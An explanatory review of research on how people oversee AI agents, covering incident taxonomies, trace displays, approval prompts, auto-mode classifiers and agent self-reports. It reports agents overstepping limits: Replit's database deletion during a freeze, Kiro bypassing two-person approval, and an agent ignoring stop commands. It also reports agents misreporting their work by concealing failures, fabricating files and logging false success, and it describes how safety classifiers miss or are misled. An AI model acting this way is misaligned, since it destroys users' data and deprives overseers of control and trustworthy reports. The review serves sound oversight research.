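| Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |
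| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what users thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person doesn't restore control | 25 | 17 |
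| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 49 | 5 |

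When an agent's role is unclear, people may not know that there is a boundary between automated and human work. At low autonomy, the confusion mostly came from chatbots' claims about themselves. Some chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists and gave invented licence numbers. At high autonomy, people could also be wrong about the authority behind a message. An AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor signed itself "Sam" and blamed a login bug on a company policy that didn't exist. Customers took this for an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

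When a system had little autonomy, unclear provenance usually involved a single piece of content with a false source, such as an article that ChatGPT invented and attributed to a real Guardian journalist. A suspicious reader could check whether the article existed. More autonomous systems tended to deliver a finished product after steps that nobody had seen. For example, Amazon created listings for independent retailers by copying from their websites without their knowledge, in some cases with the wrong prices. A shopper would normally assume that the seller had written the listing, and nothing on the page suggested otherwise.

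When people can't see what an agent is doing, they can miss a single action or a whole series. An Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee, and the couple found out only when the employee told them. Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, was tidying a desktop when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user could not see which files it was removing. A list of files awaiting deletion would at least have let the user check them.

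An intervention or handoff failure begins after someone has noticed the problem. A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems behave as intended, saw an agent built on OpenClaw start to delete her email. She repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until she went to her computer and shut down the program. By then she had lost more than 200 emails. In the low-autonomy cases, the system mostly continued unwanted behaviour in conversation, as when Replika's companion chatbots kept making sexual advances after users had rejected them.

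All 12 failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. A wrong statement at low autonomy became a wrong action at high autonomy, sometimes one that was irreversible or that harmed people who had never used the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers derived their categories from a collection in which two-thirds of the incidents were low autonomy, and revised the definitions more than sixteen times until they fitted. As the researchers acknowledge, it is therefore not very surprising that the high-autonomy incidents needed no category of their own. A failure found at both levels also may not be equally likely at both, so less autonomy might still prevent many failures.

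The counts don't show how likely each failure is, because they reflect what journalists reported. Severe failures, consumer products and English-language coverage are probably overrepresented, and successful handoffs rarely make the news. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so some differences may come from newer products rather than from autonomy. The study is even less informative about whether a plan like Cocoa's prevents failures, because it classes agents as equally autonomous whether the user approved a plan beforehand or saw only a summary afterwards.

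### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a company founder was using a coding agent from Replit under an explicit freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. The agent deleted the company's live production database, then produced a message admitting that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

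Wang and colleagues classed this as insufficient control. Showing more clearly who was responsible for what would probably not have prevented it, since the founder had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The freeze was only an instruction, given through the same channel as all the others, and the agent could fail to follow it. Denying the agent permission to alter the live database would have been a firmer boundary.

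However, permissions have to distinguish the agent from the person. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Like the first canvas prototype, which confused the designer's edits with its own, the access controls did not distinguish the person from the agent.

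### Work that doesn't divide neatly

Much work does not divide into parts that people can assign separately. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, argues that giving one part of a job to an AI makes that part more efficient but can make it fit the whole less well. For example, a person and an agent might each write a good section of a report, but the agent's findings might omit a comparison that the person promised in the introduction. Weiss recommends reviewing the agent's part against the goal of the whole task. He did not test this conceptual argument on users, but the canvas study supports it. Designers discovered some of their preferences only by watching the agent work, so they could not have put them in a plan at the start.

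Feng and colleagues largely accept this objection. They criticize systems that rigidly separate planning from execution, and they designed Cocoa so that researchers can change the plan after seeing some results. The objection is therefore good against plans that nobody can revise, but much weaker against assigning steps.

Revising the division has its own drawbacks. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which people's involvement during the work significantly improved an agent's performance but took a lot of mental effort. Users can also lose track of a plan that keeps changing. If an agent quietly took over step 4 in the literature plan, the researcher might still believe that the choice was theirs. Plover presents a revised plan as a proposal, which gives the user a chance to notice the change. When two parties are editing the same heading, even a flexible plan is too coarse, and only a record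 of individual edits like CLEO's can show who did what.

Some boundaries should stay fixed even when the person and the agent can trade other tasks. A designer loses little if the agent adjusts spacing that the designer had meant to adjust, because either of them can change it back. But the founder using Replit gained nothing from flexibility about who could delete the database. If nobody can undo a step, it makes sense to reserve it for a person in advance, show that in the plan, and enforce it through the agent's permissions.

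## Checking a web agent's record of what it did

People who hand a task to an agent usually want to do something else while it works. When they come back, they have the result and a trace, the record of plans, actions and results that the agent shows them. A trace may also include the reason for each action, links to sources, and screenshots. Much of the evidence on whether people can find mistakes by reading a trace comes from a Microsoft system called Magentic-UI.

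### What Magentic-UI shows

Microsoft released Magentic-UI in May 2025 as an open-source prototype for research on how people oversee agents, according to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*. The agent can use a web browser, run code and handle files. When a user types a request, it lists steps that the user can edit, much as in Cocoa, and does nothing until the user accepts the plan.

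In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the left half of the screen lists the agent's actions as it works, such as clicking a button or typing a search, under the plan step they belong to. When a step is complete, its actions fold away so that they don't fill the screen. The right half shows the browser live, and the user can take control of it. The system also saves screenshots, which the user can open by clicking an icon beside the matching action. When the task is finished, a final answer appears with a summary, and the user can check it by opening the actions under each step or asking the agent questions.

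Some actions need the user's approval. The developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask. These approvals can stop a bad purchase, but they don't catch a misread price, because misreading is not an irreversible action. The person reading the trace has to notice that error.

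Microsoft has since released a successor, MagenticLite. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, the company changed the browser and chat views after user studies, to make the agent's actions easier to understand.

### Three tasks and a pizza order

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

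In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, which encouraged them to look away and come back. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results are for the person and the agent together:

| Task | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the online cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website to a file | 5 of 10 |
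| Work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

This participant read the relevant line in the log, but the line was false. The agent writes its own descriptions of its actions, so if it wrongly treats a failed action as successful, its description can repeat the mistake. The participant could have caught the error by checking the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

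In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth ticket price when it couldn't find it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents can get different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

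Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Many focused on the final result, and some checked further only if something in it looked wrong. That approach catches a missing file or an absurd total, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, which usually looks like a real one.

These error rates are probably out of date. Microsoft Research reports that the largest of the new browser models it released with MagenticLite scores above 90 per cent on a standard set of 300 web tasks. Rarer errors are good for users but may give them less reason to keep checking.

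### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification gave two lists instead of the sequence of actions. The first listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met. The second listed the agent's assumptions, for example that someone buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

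Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. For each display they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and they could always open the full trace.

| Display | Correct judgements, wrong answers | Correct judgements, right answers | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | 2.75 |
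| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 2.08 |

The full trace came last in overall preference, at 3.00. But when eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking, it came first because it had the most detail.

The specification appears to be best at exposing errors, but each display was used with different tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The difference between 39 and 65 per cent is also only six judgements out of 23. Participants' written comments on their decisions are more informative than the ranking.

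### Why a sensible process persuades

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

The aquarium task shows why this is a weak reason. Suppose, with invented prices, that a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost $250. One visit costs the family $110 and four cost $440, so the passes save $190. An agent that can't find the child's price and guesses $20 will calculate that four visits cost $400 and the passes save $150.

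A flowchart could show the same steps for both runs: find the ticket prices, find the price of the passes, multiply by four, and subtract. A reviewer could rightly approve of this method without learning how the runs differ. To see the difference, the reviewer would have to check where the child's price came from, and a reviewer who is satisfied with the method has little reason to do that.

Some kinds of checking make this worse. In the third study, participants often checked things that were clearly right or wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The arithmetic in the $150 answer is correct, so anyone who redid it would probably become more confident in a wrong result. Some participants also accepted wrong answers just because they could see supporting screenshots, and some did not open all the screenshots when a claim had several.

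Still, people need to see the process to catch other errors. One participant caught a mistake by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, although the question required it. Unlike a badly executed step, a skipped step leaves a gap in the sequence.

A reviewer can also use the order of steps to see how far a mistake spreads. One participant said that after seeing an early error they would know everything after it was unreliable, and that the citation display made this hard because it could reverse the order. The specification had no order, and another participant called its context "very torn apart". People using the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display, which probably helps explain why the specification took longest. People wanted to know how the agent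 had met each requirement, and a tick beside the requirement didn't show them.

### A checklist linked to the trace

The researchers' final interface therefore kept the full trace and added the specification to it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had met it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the highlighted text and screenshots used as evidence.

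Twelve new participants used both this interface and a version of the original Magentic-UI display. They judged two right and two wrong answers with each. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
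| Time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they did not find more of them. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The four-point difference in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the original interface. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface.

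Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The ticks reflected the agent's own reasoning, so the interface showed a tick if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. The pizza log had the same problem, but here the false statement is easier to see and looks more official. One participant complained that the system always seemed "100% confident".

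Twelve participants are enough to show that experienced users sometimes study a trace and still accept a wrong answer, and to collect their reasons, but too few to measure the benefit of a new display. The interval for time on caught errors runs from a large reduction to a slight increase. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, so the true effect could be negligible or enormous, and the result comes from one of several subgroups the researchers examined. Many participants also did the task themselves on the web, which may have reduced any difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

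### What a trace leaves out

A trace normally lists what the agent did, so users can't easily tell from it what the agent failed to do. In most of the wrong attempts at the recipe task, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible, and a log has no entry for a step that wasn't taken. Participants in the later studies worried about sources the agent had never opened, and one said, "We can only validate by the path they go through".

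Traces also tend to hide searches that found nothing. A reviewer needs to know whether the agent found evidence against a claim or found no evidence either way, so the final interface used a red cross for the first and a yellow question mark for the second. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

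An agent also makes choices without asking the user. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Aquarium were not Washington residents and that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum were. The aquarium's website required users to tick a box to claim residency, while the museum's listed all prices on one page. The agent's assumption seems to have depended on each website's layout. Few users would guess this, and they could not have learned it from the plan they approved, because the choice arose only when the agent reached the page.

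Asking the user about every such choice would be exhausting. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that agents interrupt only for important choices and list the others. They also suggest summarizing dead ends, or trying several paths and giving a range of answers. For the aquarium, the agent could give one figure for residents and another for everyone else.

All this would lengthen a record that people already find too long, so designers have to remove something else. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that reviewers needed only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run to trace or verify the answer. Most of the other steps were loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts. A short record is therefore not a fault in itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that coding agents' final reports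 referred to only about one action in eleven, but how much that matters depends on which actions the reports included.

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL to pick out the pages an agent's answer is based on and reopen them as working web pages, with the agent's filters, search terms and scroll position intact. An ordinary link to a source often loses these settings. If an agent looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searches the wrong location, the user can see the mistake on the page and correct it there. The user can also remove a filter to find apartments the agent never saw, which makes up for some of what a trace omits.

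In a study with 14 participants, HANSEL reduced the time and effort people needed for the tasks they completed correctly. This is useful, but like the faster times with the checklist, it isn't evidence that people catch more errors.

HANSEL found 86 per cent of the evidence pages that human annotators had marked. The annotators treated failed attempts as steps a reviewer could skip, but some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to know about failed searches. A filter that discards every failure could hide that the agent had looked for the youth ticket price and not found it.

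### Reviewing and reusing a finished workflow

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested Trace2Flow, a system that turns an agent's completed run into a diagram similar to the flowchart but more detailed. Each box is an operation, and the lines show how data passed between operations. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, change it, and run that step again.

Twenty people who used agents at least weekly took part in 46 sessions. In each session, they judged whether an agent had completed an office task successfully and then did a similar task themselves. They had the diagram in 23 sessions, and in the other 23 they had only a chat window with the original request, a progress checklist and the result. They judged correctly in 15 of the sessions with the diagram and 7 of those without it.

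| Task | What went wrong | Chat only | With diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | Agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | Request swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books in a spreadsheet | Request left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | Agent added the old reviews as well | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

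The diagram helped most when the error changed its shape, which may explain why it did better than the flowchart. In the book task, one participant noticed that "There should be a third branch." In the applicant task, the diagram would have looked the same if the place had been real, just as a flowchart of the aquarium task looks the same whether or not the agent guessed a price. The diagram was also compared with a weaker alternative, a chat window that gave people much less detail than Magentic-UI's full trace.

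People judged wrongly in both sessions where they checked only the diagram. Those who looked at both the diagram and the output were right in 4 of 8 sessions, and those who also compared sources, for instance by checking the request against the output, were right in 11 of 13. Even without the diagram, people who made such comparisons were right in 6 of 10 sessions, against 1 of 10 for people who looked only at the output. Participants chose how to check, so some of this difference may be because people who compared sources were also more careful in other ways.

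A bigger problem is that every run in the study contained an error. A participant who called every task a failure would have had a perfect score, so the results can't show whether the diagram made people better at telling good work from bad or just more suspicious. The diagram did improve their understanding: they recalled 94 per cent of the agent's main steps on average with it, compared with 78 per cent without it.

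For the follow-up task, participants either adapted the diagram or wrote a new request with the old one available. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with a written request, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine people preferred the diagram, six preferred editing the request, and five said it depended on the task. Small changes were easier to make in the diagram, while a written request worked better for larger ones.

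Checking the agent's steps matters more when a workflow will be reused. In the customer-review task, the agent read the list of existing reviews but never used it to filter out incoming reviews that were already there. If all the incoming reviews had been new, the result would still have been correct. A user who checked only that result and saved the workflow would get duplicates as soon as an old review came in. Magentic-UI can also save plans for reuse, and users who do this should check how the agent reached its answer even when the answer is right.

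## Coding agents: approvals, reviews and the agent's own report

Software, like a saved workflow, repeats its mistakes whenever someone runs it. A developer who gives work to a coding agent has three main chances to catch a mistake before that happens: the agent's requests for permission to take some actions, the finished code change, and the short written report that the agent submits with it.

### Asking for permission

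An approval prompt shows the developer the command the agent is about to run, and the agent can't continue until the developer answers yes or no. This makes the prompt the plainest kind of work boundary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed a prompt by default before running any command or changing any file.

Dozens or hundreds of these prompts can appear in a working day, mostly for harmless actions. Approval fatigue is when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97 per cent, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex.

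A high approval rate doesn't show whether a developer is reviewing prompts carefully. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts ask to approve dangerous actions. A careful developer refuses those 5 and another 25 for other reasons, while a careless one refuses 30 at random, which stops an average of 0.15 dangerous actions. Both approve 97 per cent of the prompts, so you can only tell them apart if you know how they responded to the 5 dangerous ones.

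Anthropic ran an experiment that comes close to measuring this. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

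Anthropic published these results while announcing that it would replace most of the prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing to lose if a command destroyed someone's files. Developers working on their own code might well be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful for the prompt to be a dependable safeguard.

However, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, in ordinary language, and a developer who dislikes it can explain what should change. A shell command that comes after dozens of others offers much less to react to. Some of the gap between rejection rates for plans and commands may only mean that plans need changing more often, since rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it.

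Many developers had already turned off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among OpenAI staff, who use the company's coding agent, Codex. A sizable minority had allowed every command that began with the word "python". Such a rule allows nearly any action, including deleting a folder, because the agent can put it in a Python script.

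### When a program answers the prompt

Both companies have since moved many of these decisions to software. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files without asking. The agent can also edit files inside the project without asking, because the developer can inspect and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

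The classifier makes a quick first decision that errs towards blocking, then checks the actions it flagged more carefully. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it also let through more dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

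In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user writes "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent prepares to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. Unlike the Replit deletion, which broke an explicit ban, this case depends on how far a vague request extends. The best argument for still asking the user is that they know what they meant the request to cover.

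The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment, far more than people did. Judging by Anthropic's figures, using both the classifier and human approval would have added little protection, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but has no network access. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review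 therefore reduced the number of prompts from 720 to three.

Approval rates show very little on their own. Auto-review's approval rate is about 99 per cent, higher than that of Claude Code's supposedly inattentive users. Yet in OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, it refused about 90 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The limits on the agent stay the same, but a different reviewer decides on exceptions. "Approved" used to mean that a person had agreed, even if inattentively, and now it may mean that a program did. If the log doesn't distinguish the two, anyone who checks the work later can't see a boundary between human and automated work that the approval prompt had made visible.

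Neither company presents its classifier as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer checking one change to a customer database is better placed to catch a problem than one facing the eightieth prompt of the day, so this advice can make sense even with a detection rate of 13.6 per cent. Removing the routine prompts could help if people spend the attention they save on the changes that matter, but the companies' tests don't measure whether they do.

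### Reviewing the finished change

An agent can stay within its permissions and still write the wrong code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they deal with this. Nearly all the developers used agents several times a week.

The users rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they put their effort into writing instruction files, listing things the agent must never delete and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards. They also split jobs into small pieces so that each result would be easier to test, which gave them less reason to watch.

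Reviewing was hard because the developers didn't know the code. One who wanted to make a change as small as a font size spent quite a while working out how the agent had written that part. When the agent fixed one fault, it might also alter something else, so some developers felt they had to read everything again.

How closely developers read the agent's output depended on the job. One approved every line of code that other people's systems would rely on, while another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a demo. Between these extremes, the researchers identified four shortcuts. Developers assumed the agent's work matched its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

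Checking the plan carefully can't show whether the agent followed it or carried out each step well, because the plan is agreed before any code exists. Relying on the plan is still tempting because developers have already worked hard on it. One developer said they looked only at the plan and the end result and didn't care what the agent did in between.

Relying on tests has a better justification. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the designers wanted, nobody would need to read the code. That would divide the work clearly, with people responsible for the tests and the agent for the code. But the tests would have to be complete, and developers sometimes have the agent write them too. If the agent has misunderstood a requirement, it may well write a test that repeats the mistake, and the faulty code will pass.

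The developers had the least basis for judging an agent's work in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when the answers matched. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents that learned from similar code can easily make the same mistake.

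The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a job that nobody could do exhaustively. That seems fair, but interviews can't measure how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same large company as the researchers, and the tasks the developers gave their agents in mid-2025 were fairly small. A developer whose agent has worked all night has more code to read and is probably more tempted to skip it.

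### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when defective code passes its tests. They gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, a coding agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the provided check, and one that visibly failed the check, with a comment pointing out the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

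Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They found and fixed the silent defects in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A test with an approved $40 charge followed by a $40 refund would, because the balance should be zero but the faulty code gives $40. To think of that test, a person has to look at the requirements and ask which one the code might have broken.

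Most people did check something. This table, from the silent-defect tasks, shows where they got stuck:

| How far participants got | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

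The largest drop-off comes early, when people check the code but don't check anything relevant. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people never got beyond generic checks such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. Some had the agent write the tests, which can work if the person understands what those tests leave out.

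People who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on successful tasks and 5.8 minutes on failed ones, and they spent a larger share of that time without typing on the successful tasks. Keystroke counts would therefore be a poor measure of attention.

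After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had actually performed. Participants did much better in the second round. They ran extra checks no more often than before, but they aimed them better and understood the results better. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and became more careful. Developers at work are seldom told which bugs they have just approved, so the first-round figure of 28 per cent is probably the better guide to ordinary use. But even that figure depends heavily on which bugs the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

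A visible failure may also make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed the silent defect 12 times out of 24 when it came in the task right after the failure, but just once out of 11 when the agent had produced one correct solution in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### What the agent writes about its own work

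The agent's written report could help with the step where most people got stuck by telling them what still needs checking. It can do this, unlike the other displays, because the model writes it freely. A log of commands and test results, like a web agent's trace, has no entry for a step that never happened, and usually none for an assumption. The developer will learn of these from the report only if the model mentions them. In effect, the model sets the boundary between its own work and the developer's, since the developer takes on what it lists as unchecked or unfinished and anything it omits looks finished.

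Suppose, in an invented case, that a developer asks an agent to add refunds to a sports club's billing program. The agent could end with this report:

*Done. Refunds now work and all tests pass.*

It could also describe exactly the same work like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Did | Changed the balance calculation so that refunds reduce what a member owes |
| Tested | Ran the 14 existing tests and all passed; none of them includes a refund |
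| Assumed | A refund counts from the day the club issues it, not the day of the original charge |
| Left undone | The monthly statement still leaves out refunds; no connection to the payment company, so no trial refund |

All the tests did pass, so that part of the short report is true. But the agent didn't check its claim that refunds work. A reader of the longer version knows to write a test with a refund in it, ask the club's treasurer about dates, and finish the statement. Reading it takes perhaps twenty seconds more.

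Dissanayake and colleagues similarly recommend that coding systems clarify what a passing check establishes and highlight the requirements that no test has covered. They haven't tried this, so their study doesn't show whether it would raise the 39 per cent. A longer report also can't help much when the agent has misread a requirement without any sign of trouble, because the agent will list the wrong behaviour under "did".

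Each of the four parts of an agent's report can be false. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed that they had failed at a task. Some gave results with nothing to support them, some substituted other sources for ones they couldn't open, and some fabricated files. One developer in the interview study estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10 per cent of the time, while sounding very confident.

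Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own explanations from a session before auto mode's classifier sees it, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In a trial that left in both those explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier was worse at spotting actions that overstepped. This is a reason for developers to look at the code, or at least the test results, before they read the agent's account of them.

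Some of the rules that AI companies publish for their models' behaviour apply to reports. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists several ways to limit the harm from an assistant's mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users information (OpenAI, 2025). An agent that followed this advice would presumably mention that it had never tested a refund, but the advice is too general to settle what every report should contain. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

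Publishing a rule doesn't mean that models follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as partly a target, not a claim that the company's models already follow it perfectly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models comply, but these did not yet cover agents, the systems most likely to claim they have finished a job. The Linux kernel's rule that an AI assistant must state when it hasn't tested a fix is much narrower, and a maintainer can often check compliance by asking for the test output.

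Mitchell and colleagues propose two ways to catch false reports. One is to give the agent an impossible task, such as summarizing a file that the tester has deleted, and see whether it reports the problem. The other is to compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. The second method would expose a claim about a test that never ran. It would be less useful for checking the "assumed" line in the billing example, because the log has no entry to compare it with.

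### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Even when an agent's report is honest, the reader must be able to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people gradually lose this ability by overseeing agents ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Their evidence includes the interview study, which Passi also worked on.

People who use a coding agent have to approve commands, follow the plan and foresee side effects while trying to get their own work done. The information arrives faster than they can read it. Most of the decisions are routine, so people get used to making them quickly. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose practice in the skills they will need when something goes wrong.

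Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument. Companies can use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth, confident summaries and simplified plans, which will make reviewers even less careful.

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts added up, which gives some direct support to the claim that attention fades during a session. This doesn't establish the claim about skills, which concerns a lasting loss, because a tired person can recover after a night's sleep.

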